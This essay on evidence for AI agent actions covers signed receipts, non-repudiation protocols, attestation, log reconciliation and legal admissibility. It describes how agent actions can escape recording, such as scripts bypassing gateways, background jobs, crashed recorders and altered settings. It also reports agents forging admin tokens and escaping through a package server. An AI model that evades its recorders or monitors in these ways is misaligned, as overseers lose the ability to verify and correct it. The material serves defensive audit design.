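A key held by the agent process is easy to misuse, because an agent with a shell may be able to read the key file or call the signing program. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) gives the signing key to the platform that runs the log, so that an agent can't forge its own audit trail. This protects the retailer from the agent, but not from the operator if it also runs the platform.

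Two parties can also sign the same record. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes a format that lets the caller add its own signature to the record of a call. If the operator and the database provider had both signed one record of the deletion, neither could later present different arguments for that call. A May 2026 version of Gomes Marques' *Compliance Receipts Profile* adds a field meant to show that two agents handled identical data, even if an attacker controlled a system between them. But a second signature is of little use if the other party can refuse to provide it.

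### Who signs first?

The operator's harness is the client in this exchange and the database provider's tool server is the server. Before the server deletes anything, the provider wants proof that the client ordered the deletion, and the operator wants proof that the server received the order. If the client signs first and the server never replies, the provider has the operator's signature but the operator has no proof of receipt. If the server signs first, it acknowledges a request it hasn't received.

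The receiver needs evidence of origin and the sender needs evidence of receipt, as Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou (2002) put it in *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols*. In *A fair non-repudiation protocol* (1996), Zhou and Gollmann call a protocol fair if it gives neither side an advantage over the other. Their solution splits the message into an encrypted text and the key that opens it, and it uses a trusted third party. For the deletion, it would work like this:

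1. The client encrypts the request with a new key. It signs the encrypted text and sends it to the server, which can't read it yet.
2. The server signs a receipt for the encrypted text and returns it.
3. The client signs the key and sends it to the third party.
4. The third party signs a confirmation that contains the key and makes it available to both sides.
5. The server fetches the confirmation, decrypts the request and carries it out. The client fetches the same confirmation as evidence.

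Every signature also covers a label for this exchange, so nobody can combine the encrypted text of one request with the key of another.

At the end, the server has the client's signature on the encrypted text and the third party's confirmation of the key, which together prove what the client requested. The client has the server's receipt and the same confirmation, which together prove that the request was available to the server. If the exchange stops before step 4, neither side has complete evidence. The client can't complete its evidence without giving the server access to the key. The third party handles only the key, so it never learns what the client asked the server to delete.

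In *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, Bella and Paulson used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol is fair and its evidence is valid. But Kim, Park and Baek point out in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol* that the sender alone decides whether to submit the key. The operator could wait for hours after step 2, leaving the provider unsure whether a request was coming. The provider could limit this wait by putting a deadline in its receipt.

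Sending every key through a third party would also be slow for an agent that makes thousands of calls. *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (Zhou and Gollmann, 1997) describes a variant that involves the third party only when one side fails to get its evidence.

Proof that the server received a request does not prove that the server carried it out. To get equally strong evidence of the result, the two sides would have to repeat the exchange in the other direction, this time with the result as the message (for example, "4,000 rows deleted"). This might be worthwhile for a large payment or a bulk deletion, but hardly for a file read. An outside gateway that forwarded both messages and signed a record of each would be simpler, but it would have access to their contents.

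### Tying consent to one action

The user's own device has to sign the exact action to show that she consented, because neither the operator nor the provider can consent for her. In the deleted-rows case, the harness could send the proposed call to her phone, which would show her the tool, the cut-off date, the option to skip open orders, the database and the number of rows affected. If she agreed, the phone would sign a hash of the call together with a one-time number and an expiry time, such as 14:15.

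The gateway would then hash the call it was about to forward. It would refuse the call if the hash differed from the signed one, the approval had expired, or someone had already used the one-time number. The harness had dropped the option to skip open orders, so the gateway would have blocked the deletion. It would not have detected the wrong login dates, because they were in the database, not the call. Seeing 4,000 rows on the screen might have made the user suspicious.

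She also has to trust the phone to sign what it displays. If the operator wrote the app, she can plausibly claim that it showed her something different from what it signed. That claim would be weaker if an unrelated company wrote the app.

Kodathala's gateway requires only a verified message behind each call. That message might just be "clear inactive accounts", and the user never sees the call's arguments. Kodathala explicitly excludes from the gateway's threat model destructive actions that an authorised owner is allowed to take.

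A delegation token is a signed statement that an agent may take a range of actions for someone within certain limits, for example changing the customer table until 15:00. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) proposes an addition to OAuth, a widely used system for giving programs limited access to accounts. Each time one agent passes work to another, a signed receipt records which token issuer added the new agent, and the receipts are linked. A database provider could use them to check the earlier steps without relying only on the latest token's issuer.

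Such a chain could show that a sub-agent had the user's permission to delete rows, but not that she had agreed to delete these 4,000, so high-risk actions also need a signed approval.

### The excuse of a stolen key

A signer can deny a signature by claiming that someone else had the key. This is sometimes true. In July, OpenAI's agents forged administrator tokens with a stolen signing key. But a dishonest operator could also make the claim falsely, and could even publish its own private key so that anyone might have made the signature.

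The usual remedy for a stolen key is revocation. The holder reports the theft, and a public list shows the key as invalid from that time. Earlier signatures should remain valid, but a signature alone doesn't prove when someone made it. A thief who signs after the revocation can write an earlier time in the record. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, therefore warns readers not to treat the time in a receipt as evidence when an attacker may control the machine.

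A timestamp from an outside authority proves that a signature existed by a certain time. Suppose the user's phone signs the approval at 14:05, the operator has the signature timestamped at 14:06, and the user reports the phone stolen at 15:00. The signature existed by 14:06, so a thief can't have made it after the report. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) treats all receipts signed with a stolen key as suspect, which is too pessimistic for receipts with an outside timestamp from before the theft.

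The user can still say that the thief took the phone at 13:00 and that she noticed only later. Protected key storage makes this less believable. A security chip can sign without releasing the private key, so a thief needs the phone itself, and also the user's fingerprint if the chip requires one for each signature. Malicious software could still show her one action and have the chip sign another.

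A chip gives weaker protection on the operator's server, where nobody is present to confirm each signature. It stops an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the server can use the chip to sign false receipts. Some hardware can restrict a key to approved software, which helps if that software is sound. If the operator replaces keys often, a thief has less time to use a copied one.

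### Three proposed receipt formats

Sharif, Farley and Sahu published their formats as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF. The versions compared here are Sharif's version 01 (19 August 2026), Farley's version 03 (August 2026) and Sahu's version 00 (16 August 2026). A draft expires after six months at most, and its author can replace it at any time.

All three are proposals by individuals, and the IETF has not endorsed them. Sharif's draft is labelled "Standards Track", but this is only the author's intention, and the IETF's page for the first version lists no publication stream. Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a meeting on the wider subject, which the IETF declined in July 2026. Adoption is hard to judge. Farley lists 11 implementations, but eight come from the author's own organisation and none of the other three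 signs receipts.

| | Sharif | Farley | Sahu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The agent, or a separate recorder | Whoever decides on the call, such as a gateway | The component next to the agent that enforces the rules |
| Signature | Optional | Required | Required |
| Main fields | Agent, session, action, outcome, and whether the record came before or after the action | Tool, decision, time, issuer; optional policy hash | Action, parameters, success, time; optional agent and user |
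| Tool arguments | Hash only | Forbidden; optional hash | Allowed, but hashes preferred for sensitive content |
| Link to the previous record | Required | Optional | Required |
| Limits its author states | Agents that record themselves may omit or alter records | Stolen keys; missing final receipts; permission does not prove execution | Stolen keys; unrecorded actions; missing final receipts; unproven times |

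Sharif's draft contradicts itself about whose key signs the records. For agents with an externally certified identity, it recommends that an independent component write the records and sign them with its own key. But its instructions for signing and checking use the agent's key, so a program that followed them would reject the independent component's signatures. The example doesn't show which key is intended, because none of its six records is signed. Sharif also claims that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is wrong if the operator runs the recorder, or if the recorder's own rule should have stopped the call.

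Farley explains the limits of a receipt most clearly. A receipt that reads "delete_accounts: allow" proves that the gateway permitted the call, but not that the call ran or what it returned. Farley recommends a separate receipt after the tool has finished. However, none of the six types of receipt defined in the draft is specifically for the result of a tool call.

Sahu's receipts must record whether the action succeeded. The signing component may report "success: true" only because the tool server returned no error, so that value is weaker evidence of the deletion than the provider's row count.

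Anyone checking a signature also needs to know whose public key to use. Sahu's receipts include the key, which makes them easy to check. But an attacker could replace a receipt with one that contains the attacker's own key and is signed with it, and the signature would be valid. Sahu therefore requires the checking program to compare the key with one obtained independently. Farley forbids programs from relying on a key inside the receipt unless an outside source confirms it, because a valid signature would otherwise give false assurance.

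None of the three formats requires the user's signature. Sharif's can record that a person intervened and Sahu's can name the user, but the recorder fills in those fields. Farley's has an optional evidence list that can include claims signed by another party, including claims about consent. Farley counts such a claim as independent evidence only if the receipt signer does not control the other party's key. But the claim does not have to identify the tool call, so the operator could attach one consent to several receipts. To prevent this, the user's phone would have to include a hash of the exact deletion in the claim it signs.

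## How can an outsider know that no action went unrecorded?

A signed receipt ties its signer to a call that somebody recorded. In the deleted-rows case, the script that changed 3,100 login dates at 14:03 bypassed the gateway, so the retailer has no receipt to check. To rule out such gaps, the retailer needs evidence from outside the log: how the operator had connected the recorder to the database, which software the recorder ran, and what other parties recorded at the same time.

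### Two afternoons with the same log

If an agent makes three calls that a gateway records and a fourth that never reaches the gateway, the logs, hashes, signatures and anchors are the same as if it had made only three. A program that checks only these data therefore cannot detect the fourth call.

A stricter log format does not show an outsider that every action was recorded. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes that an independent custodian hold an operator's records and check that each one follows from the last, so the operator could not submit record 8 directly after record 6. But the operator's own software captures and numbers the actions, so an action it misses gets no number and leaves no gap in the sequence.

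Nian and colleagues define an "action coverage rate" as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. The log shows how many actions were recorded, but the total number must come from another source. They also concede that one of their measures cannot distinguish a step that never happened, such as an approval, from one that happened but was not recorded. They suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each step may be necessary. A start marker without an end marker would reveal an interrupted step, but if the recorder missed the whole step, the log would contain neither marker.

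### Completeness by construction

Keita and Homan place the condition on the system instead of the log. Their definition of agent non-repudiation covers a chosen set of designated actions, and they call the record complete by construction if "no execution path lets a designated effect occur before its entry is committed". In such a system, if the login dates have changed, an entry for the change must exist. But an entry doesn't prove that the change happened, because a machine can crash after writing the entry and before running the command.

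To meet this condition, the operator has to close every path to the database that avoids the recorder. For example, it could store the database password only in the gateway and have the firewall reject connections from anywhere else. A single forgotten path, like the package server through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet, breaks the guarantee. *hark*, an early open-source project, tries to reduce this risk by using the same component to contain and record an agent.

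The recorder must also block a call whenever it cannot write the entry. It must store the entry where it will survive a crash, because a crash would erase an entry held only in memory without restoring any rows the agent had deleted. Security engineers call a component that checks every access a reference monitor. James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force required such a component to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test fully.

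The extra delay is small. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks and records each tool call before it runs. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and it added more than about 23 milliseconds to only 1% of calls. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

The loss of availability is a bigger problem. If the recorder works 99.9% of the time, the agent can't act for about 43 minutes a month, and an outage could stop it halfway through moving a customer's data. A backup recorder would shorten the outages, but the two recorders would have to agree on the order of entries. An operator may instead let calls through during an outage and write the entries afterwards. The design then no longer guarantees a complete record, and an intruder who can crash the recorder can choose when to act unrecorded.

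Sharif's draft for the IETF allows such gaps. If a crash prevents the recorder from writing an entry, the draft requires an error record documenting the gap once the agent resumes. That record helps an honest operator explain what happened, but the agent may have acted during the gap.

Telling the agent to log its own actions does not meet the condition, however well the agent follows instructions, because the harness can still run a deletion that has no log entry.

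### Does K-Veritas meet the condition?

Keita and Homan built K-Veritas mainly to record scientific experiments. A researcher types the program's name before a command, and K-Veritas records the output, hashes of the source files and hardware use. It sends a single hash of this record to a server, which signs the hash with a key that the researcher never holds.

K-Veritas can also record an agent's actions. The server first signs an opening record that fixes the set of designated actions. A hook at the point where the harness hands calls to tools then adds each designated action to a hash chain before the action takes effect. At the end, the server signs the chain's final hash. Keita and Homan claim that the hook ensures completeness by construction.

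The claim is plausible for calls that pass through the hook if a failed hook blocks the call. The paper does not specify whether it does, and some harnesses run the tool anyway when a hook crashes.

A shell command is harder to cover. If the agent runs "python fix_dates.py", the hook can record the command and its output, which might be just "done". The script itself can do any of these things without creating another entry:

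- send 3,100 updates to the database;
- download and run a second script;
- start a background process that continues after the command has finished;
- schedule a job for midnight, when the session is over.

Whether the record is still complete depends on which actions are designated for recording. If only tool calls are designated, one entry for the shell command is enough. But Keita and Homan also give file writes as an example of a designated action, and a script can write a file without a separate tool call, so the hook would miss that write. They state that the guarantee is "exactly as broad as" the designation, but a hook at the tool boundary can provide that guarantee only for actions that cross the boundary.

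Khare, who develops another tool for recording agents, explains that each recording method covers a different part of a session. A hook can record only the events that its harness sends, and a proxy can record only the requests that pass through it.

K-Veritas records more when it monitors experiments. One published record counts 128 files read and 24 subprocesses, which are programs started by the original command. Keita and Homan don't describe similar monitoring for agents, and all of their sample records are of experiments. Even a list of subprocesses would not show the commands that a script sent to a database. For the login dates, a better solution is to put the recorder directly in front of the database and withhold the database password from the script, so that the script has to send its updates through the recorder.

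The chain is also vulnerable during the session. In Keita and Homan's construction, the server signs only the opening record and the final hash, so until the session ends, an operator who controls the machine could rebuild the chain without an entry and have the new final hash signed. Their definition rules out only changes made after the session, but an agent's session can last for days. Sending each hash to the server immediately would fix this, though every tool call would then have to wait for the server.

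Keita and Homan admit that software alone can't protect the record from someone who controls the operating system or the hardware. A modified operating system or malicious firmware (the software built into a device) can feed false data to the recorder. Anyone who steals the server's signing key can sign any record. A user can also run an experiment outside K-Veritas, so that it goes unrecorded.

Keita and Homan argue that their tool, K-Veritas, still makes fraud harder. Inventing a result currently takes only a text editor, but with K-Veritas a cheat would have to run a real computation or compromise the operating system's kernel. Compromising the kernel is easier for an agent's operator, which administers the machine and can install any kernel. The researchers plan to add hardware-backed attestation next.

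### Comparing independent records

Accountants look for missing payments by comparing a company's books with its bank statements. Investigators can reconcile an agent's record with other parties' logs in the same way. Suppose the retailer's database log covered reads as well as changes, and the two records looked like this:

| Time | Gateway's record, kept by the operator | Database log, kept by the retailer |
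|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | call_79: count inactive accounts | Read from the customer table |
| 14:03 | – | Update of 3,100 login dates |
| 14:04 | call_80: read the open orders | – |
| 14:06 | call_81: delete inactive accounts | Deletion of 4,000 rows |

The gateway's record and the database log each have three entries, and the gateway's call numbers have no gap, so comparing totals or looking for gaps would find nothing wrong. Only matching the entries one by one shows that call_80 is missing from the database log and the update is missing from the gateway's record. Call_80 may have an innocent explanation, such as a lost connection. The update is the action the gateway didn't record, and the retailer can now ask the operator how it reached the database.

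Real records rarely match one to one. A tool may send several database commands for one call, or retry after an error, so the investigator needs to know how each tool works. Shared identifiers make matching easier. Emirdag's format has a field for references, such as payment numbers, to records in outside systems. Kühlewind's draft for the IETF proposes that every participant keep its own audit record and pass identifying information along with the request.

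Network logs can show which outside services the agent contacted, and therefore whom to ask for records. They usually give the time, destination and amount of data, but not the content. Billing records can also reveal gaps. If the model company billed for 14 requests in a session but the harness's trace contains only 13, the unrecorded request may have led to a tool call that is also missing from the trace.

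Reconciliation requires someone to compare the records, and its reliability depends on how independent the record keepers are of each other. If the operator runs both the gateway and the firewall, it can remove the same event from both logs. Some actions also leave no outside record, such as when an agent copies customer data it has already received into a file on the operator's machine.

A match between two logs supports the matching entries, but it can't show that both logs are complete. According to the documentation for Tracevity, a tool for checking agents' traces, a provider's record can corroborate an action, but the tool can't prove that "omitted evidence never existed".

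### Attesting the recorder

Remote attestation can show an outsider that a particular recorder was running, even on the operator's own machine. It relies on a processor that can isolate a program from the machine's administrator and sign a statement about it. For the gateway in the deleted-rows case, it could work like this:

1. The gateway's developers publish its source code and the hash that the processor should compute for the finished build. If the build is reproducible, anyone can compile the source and get the same hash.
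2. The operator starts the gateway in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents, and this hash is called the measurement.
3. The gateway creates a pair of signing keys inside the virtual machine. It asks the processor for a statement containing the measurement, a hash of the public key and a random number from the outsider. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement.
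4. The processor signs the statement with a key that its maker has certified.
5. A checking service verifies the signature and the firmware version, then compares the measurement with the published one.
6. If they match, the retailer accepts receipts signed with the gateway's key.

In the IETF's RATS architecture, the virtual machine is the Attester, the checking service is the Verifier and the retailer is the Relying Party. The processor's maker, which vouches for the hardware, is the Endorser, and the developers, who supply the expected measurement, are the Reference Value Provider. The retailer should choose the Verifier or run it itself, because an operator that controlled the Verifier could make it approve anything.

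The statement must include the public key, because otherwise the operator could run an approved gateway for show and sign the receipts with a different program. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents from different organisations, similarly keeps the signing key in a trusted kernel, out of the agent's reach. According to the paper, a valid signature shows that the named agent performed the recorded action, unless somebody compromised the kernel. The signature doesn't show whether the agent also took actions that went unrecorded.

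The measurement may also leave out settings that the gateway loads after it starts. If one of those settings controls whether shell commands are recorded, the operator could turn that recording off without changing the measurement. The gateway should therefore include a hash of its settings in the signed statement and block any change to them without a new signed statement.

An ordinary measurement describes the software at launch, but an intruder may alter it hours later. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, calls continuous attestation "largely undefined" in *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, its announcement of a draft specification. The specification, *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), divides the evidence into three layers: the hardware and its firmware, the software image, and the state of the kernel and programs while they run. Repeated checks would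 help, but an intruder might still change the recorder after one check and restore it before the next.

Some proposals apply attestation directly to agents' records. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an IETF draft on records of agents' conversations, aims to use remote attestation (RATS) evidence to show how the software recorded a conversation.

### What TRACE records

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification that combines attestation with a summary of an agent's session. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August 2026 that OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, had contributed TRACE to the foundation. The foundation describes TRACE as the joint work of OPAQUE, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, but TII (2026) lists Microsoft as a supporter, not a founding collaborator.

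The project's page for *TRACE v0.1* includes a sample record for a payments agent:

| Part | Sample content | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | AMD's SEV-SNP protection and a measurement | The published measurement of the expected software |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, version 1.2.0, mode "enforce" | The rules themselves |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | A reason to believe that this model answered |
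| Data | "Confidential" | The basis for this label |
| Tool calls | One hash and a count of three | The transcript of the calls |
| Build | SLSA level 2 and a hash | The full build provenance |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the Verifier's address | A reason to trust that Verifier |
| Publication | A link to a public registry | A check that the registry contains the record |

The record also contains a public key and the agent's identity, but it does not list the individual tool calls. If the operator later supplied a transcript with two calls, the retailer could detect the omission from the count and any changed entry from the hash. But the retailer could not reconstruct the calls if the operator refused to supply the transcript or had lost it.

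The count covers only the calls that reached the recorder. TRACE's reference software enforces its rules on calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A script that contacted the database directly would not add to the count. If the harness started the script with a shell command sent through MCP, that command would count as one call, however many rows the script changed.

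Another weakness in the sample is its hash of the weights (the numbers that make up a model) for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A customer normally reaches such a model over the internet, so the processor in the customer's own machine can't measure the weights. The hash would have to come from the company that serves the model. The sample's issue time is also in June 2025, a year before the date in its registry link. This is probably a mistake, but a checking program should reject a real record with that mismatch.

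TRACE's specification supports a claim about the software, the rules and the calls that passed through a recorder. This is narrower than the claim by OPAQUE's chief executive, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine (2026), that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems account for many downloads of Python packages, so this is weak evidence that companies are using TRACE. The project's page still calls version 0.1 a developer preview that may change.

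### What attestation leaves unproved

A matching measurement shows that the operator ran the published software, but that software may have a flaw. For example, attestation at launch would have shown that OpenAI's package server was running the expected program, but that program contained the flaw that the agents exploited. The retailer or an auditor still has to read the recorder's code and confirm that it writes each entry before forwarding the call.

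Attestation of the gateway also doesn't rule out other routes to the database. The database provider could help close them by accepting changes only from clients that prove they hold the attested gateway's key, which would block a script without that key. The provider would have to apply this rule to every account that can change the table, including its own administrators' accounts. It could give the retailer a signed list of those accounts to check, but the retailer would then depend on the provider's honesty.

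The whole chain of evidence also depends on the hardware. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on these protections:

| Attack | Reported result | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Broke Intel's SGX protection and the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP | About $50 |
| WireTap | Extracted an attestation key from a server using Intel's SGX | Under $1,000 |
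| TEE.fail | Extracted Intel attestation keys on newer machines, and secret keys from virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

With a stolen attestation key, an operator could sign a statement that the approved gateway was running when it was not. TEE.fail also showed that its attack could undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. TRACE relies on Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100, so these results are directly relevant to its records.

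Intel and AMD replied that these protections are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access to the memory. That limit is reasonable for a customer who wants protection from other users of a well-guarded data centre. It is less reassuring for the retailer, because an operator that owns its servers has both physical access and a motive. An operator that rents a machine from a large cloud company would need help from someone at that company, which makes such an attack much less likely.

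### Proving which model ran

The model company can use the same hardware to attest its answers. It runs the model on protected processors, and the signed statement identifies the serving software and includes a hash of the weights. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, Zhu and colleagues found that the protection slowed most typical language model requests by less than 7% and barely slowed large models. If the weights are secret, an outsider can't check the hash against a public copy, but the company can commit to a hash in advance so that customers can see whether it later switches models.

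A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights secret and does not depend on protected hardware, but it is far slower. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. Basu still reported delays of minutes in 2026. Such delays might be acceptable for a single disputed answer, but not for an agent that calls a model hundreds of times an hour.

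Either method could show that a particular model generated a "delete_accounts" call in response to a given context, but not that the harness ran it unchanged.

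## What weight do such records carry in law and audits?

A valid signature on a receipt supports the claim that somebody used a particular private key to sign these exact bytes. A court hearing the deleted-rows dispute would have to decide legal questions that no signature settles: whether to admit the record as evidence, how much of it to believe, and which person or company has to pay.

### Why a signer can still deny an action

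Legal non-repudiation, in Shirey's sense, depends on evidence of who controlled the key, and even that may not be enough. Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli pointed out in 2000 that under common law a person can dispute a signature as a forgery, or admit that it is hers and still escape its effect if someone obtained it by fraud or undue influence. The user in the deleted-rows case could also argue that she had no authority to approve a deletion for the retailer. No cryptographic scheme can rule out these arguments, because they concern events outside the computation.

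A good signature makes a denial harder to believe. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, a signature is attributed to a person if it was her act. The other side can show this in any way, including with evidence that a security procedure worked. If the user's phone had required her fingerprint before signing the exact deletion, her denial would probably fail without evidence of theft or malicious software.

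Courts can also trust a machine's records too much. Between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, often because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. English law presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't, and the defendants had little means of finding such evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts remotely. A hash chain with an outside witness might have exposed later changes to the records, but it would not have shown that a shortfall was false when Horizon first recorded it.

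A record also cannot shift the blame to the agent, because software is not a legal person. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A record showing that the operator's harness dropped the option to skip open orders would help the retailer's case, but how much of the loss the operator has to cover would still depend on the contract.

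### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as screening job applicants (Annex III), and those in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). An agent that tidies a customer table would probably fall outside both groups, but it would be covered if the retailer used it to rank job applicants.

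The log must record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That log must give the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose".

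Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, to keep logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Each must keep only the logs under its control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the operator hosted everything, the retailer might therefore have no duty to keep the logs and no copy of them. Article 21 lets authorities demand a provider's logs, but it doesn't give that right to a customer in a dispute.

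None of these articles mentions hashes, signatures or outside witnesses. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or output, but an operator that rewrites its own log is not an outsider. An ordinary editable file could arguably satisfy Article 12 if it recorded the required events.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a different criticism, that logs of tool calls, inputs and outputs fall short of Article 12 where people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. This is one reading of Article 12, which is general and does not list these things. But a log that omits approvals would make human oversight hard to monitor.

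The duties do not apply yet. After a 2026 amendment, they apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Sharif's draft, which offers a checklist for complying with the Act, still gives August 2026. It also wrongly attributes to Article 12 a retention period, which is in Articles 19 and 26, and a duty to follow recognised standards, which Article 12 does not contain.

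### Presumptions for qualified services

A separate EU law, the eIDAS regulation, does give some electronic records extra weight. Courts may not reject an electronic signature, seal (an organisation's equivalent of a signature) or timestamp merely because it is electronic or falls short of the law's highest grade, "qualified". For qualified services, the court starts from a presumption that the other side has to rebut. A 2024 amendment added electronic ledgers, which include some blockchains, to the regulation.

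| Qualified service | What the court presumes | What stays open in the deleted-rows case |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | The data came from the named organisation and have not changed | Whether the user approved anything |
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data have not changed since | Whether an entry was true when the operator wrote it |
| Ledger | The records are in their true order and have not changed | Whether the script at 14:03 has a record |
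| Registered delivery | The identified sender sent the data, and the identified addressee received them, at the stated times | Whether the provider carried out the request |

The presumption for registered delivery resembles what Zhou and Gollmann's protocol achieves with cryptography, except that a supervised company vouches for the exchange.

An ordinary agent log gets none of these presumptions. A qualified service must come from a provider that a national authority supervises and that passes an audit at least every two years. A qualified seal also needs a certificate from such a provider and a certified device to hold the key. An operator that generates its own key on its own server meets none of these conditions, and an anchor on a public blockchain such as Ethereum normally doesn't come from a qualified provider. A court can still admit these records and decide how much weight to give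 them.

If the operator bought a qualified seal and applied it to the log, the court would presume that the log had not changed since the sealing. That presumption would not help the retailer if the operator had removed the date change and rebuilt the log before sealing it. To rebut the operator's version, the retailer would need older evidence, such as a hash that a witness stored at 14:10.

### Machine records in US courts

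The standard for authenticating a record in US federal court is low. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. For a machine's output, a party can meet this standard under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result.

Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace a witness on this point. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which experts normally identify by hash. The retailer's database engineer could certify how pgAudit records commands, and a forensic technician could certify that the copy in court has the same hash as the original file. The operator would get notice and a chance to object.

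A certificate under Rule 902(13) or 902(14) does not show that a log's content is true. Under the official note on Rule 902(13), quoted in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the other side can still argue that the information is unreliable. A Rule 902(14) certificate shows that a copy matches its source, but the hashes would also match if the operator had altered the log before the technician copied it.

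The rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, is a smaller obstacle. Courts have often held that it does not cover fully automatic records, because no person made a statement. A federal appeals court decided this in 2015 for coordinates generated by Google Earth. But an agent's log also contains statements by people, such as the user's request. The retailer can use the operator's own statements against the operator, but the operator may need an exception to the rule, such as the one for regular business records. A judge can refuse that exception if the way the record was prepared suggests it is untrustworthy.

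### Does proposed Rule 707 reach logs?

The committee that drafts these rules, which Furman chairs, worried that a party could present an AI system's conclusions without an expert for the other side to question. Its proposed Rule 707, published in August 2025, would have applied the reliability tests for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence. WLF (2026), a legal advocacy group, objected that the term, read literally, covers a computer printout. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an association of trial lawyers feared that the rule would also cover location data and surveillance footage.

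In May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed with that text. It drafted a narrower version that covers only AI output and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced it. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at a meeting on 15 October struggled to separate "AI-generated" evidence from the ordinary use of software. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were close to shelving the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years away from taking effect.

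Neither version is likely to cover an ordinary log of tool calls, because both apply only where a human witness giving the same information would count as an expert. An engineer who testified that the database had deleted 4,000 rows would be stating a fact, not an expert opinion. But the rule could cover an AI system's analysis of logs, such as Wijk and colleagues' use of a language model to search for falsified tool calls. The agent's own explanation of why it deleted the rows is harder to classify.

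A log could still affect whether a court admits such an analysis. In its draft note, the committee tells judges to consider which records an AI system keeps, which it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A party that alleges fabrication by generative AI would first have to present evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher bar than usual. The draft covers text, so it could apply to a false log that the operator had asked a language model to write, but the ordinary low bar would apply if an employee had typed the same log by hand. The draft does not seem urgent to everyone, since only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had encountered a deepfake challenge.

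Rule 901(b)(9) may change too. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a memo to the committee arguing that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability. The memo also warned that repealing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

### Standards and audits

Technical standards may specify what the AI Act states only in general terms, but the ones on logging are unfinished. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. It was still a final draft in September 2026. DIN, the German standards body, already calls it "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" in its *Artificial intelligence*, but lists the German version as a project, so the year does not mean that the standard is in force.

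A European draft, EN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. By June it had only reached enquiry, when national bodies comment, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). VDE, a German engineering association, lists the draft's topics, which include choosing which events to log based on risk and logging for monitoring after sale. The list does not include protection against an operator that rewrites its own log, though the final text may address it.

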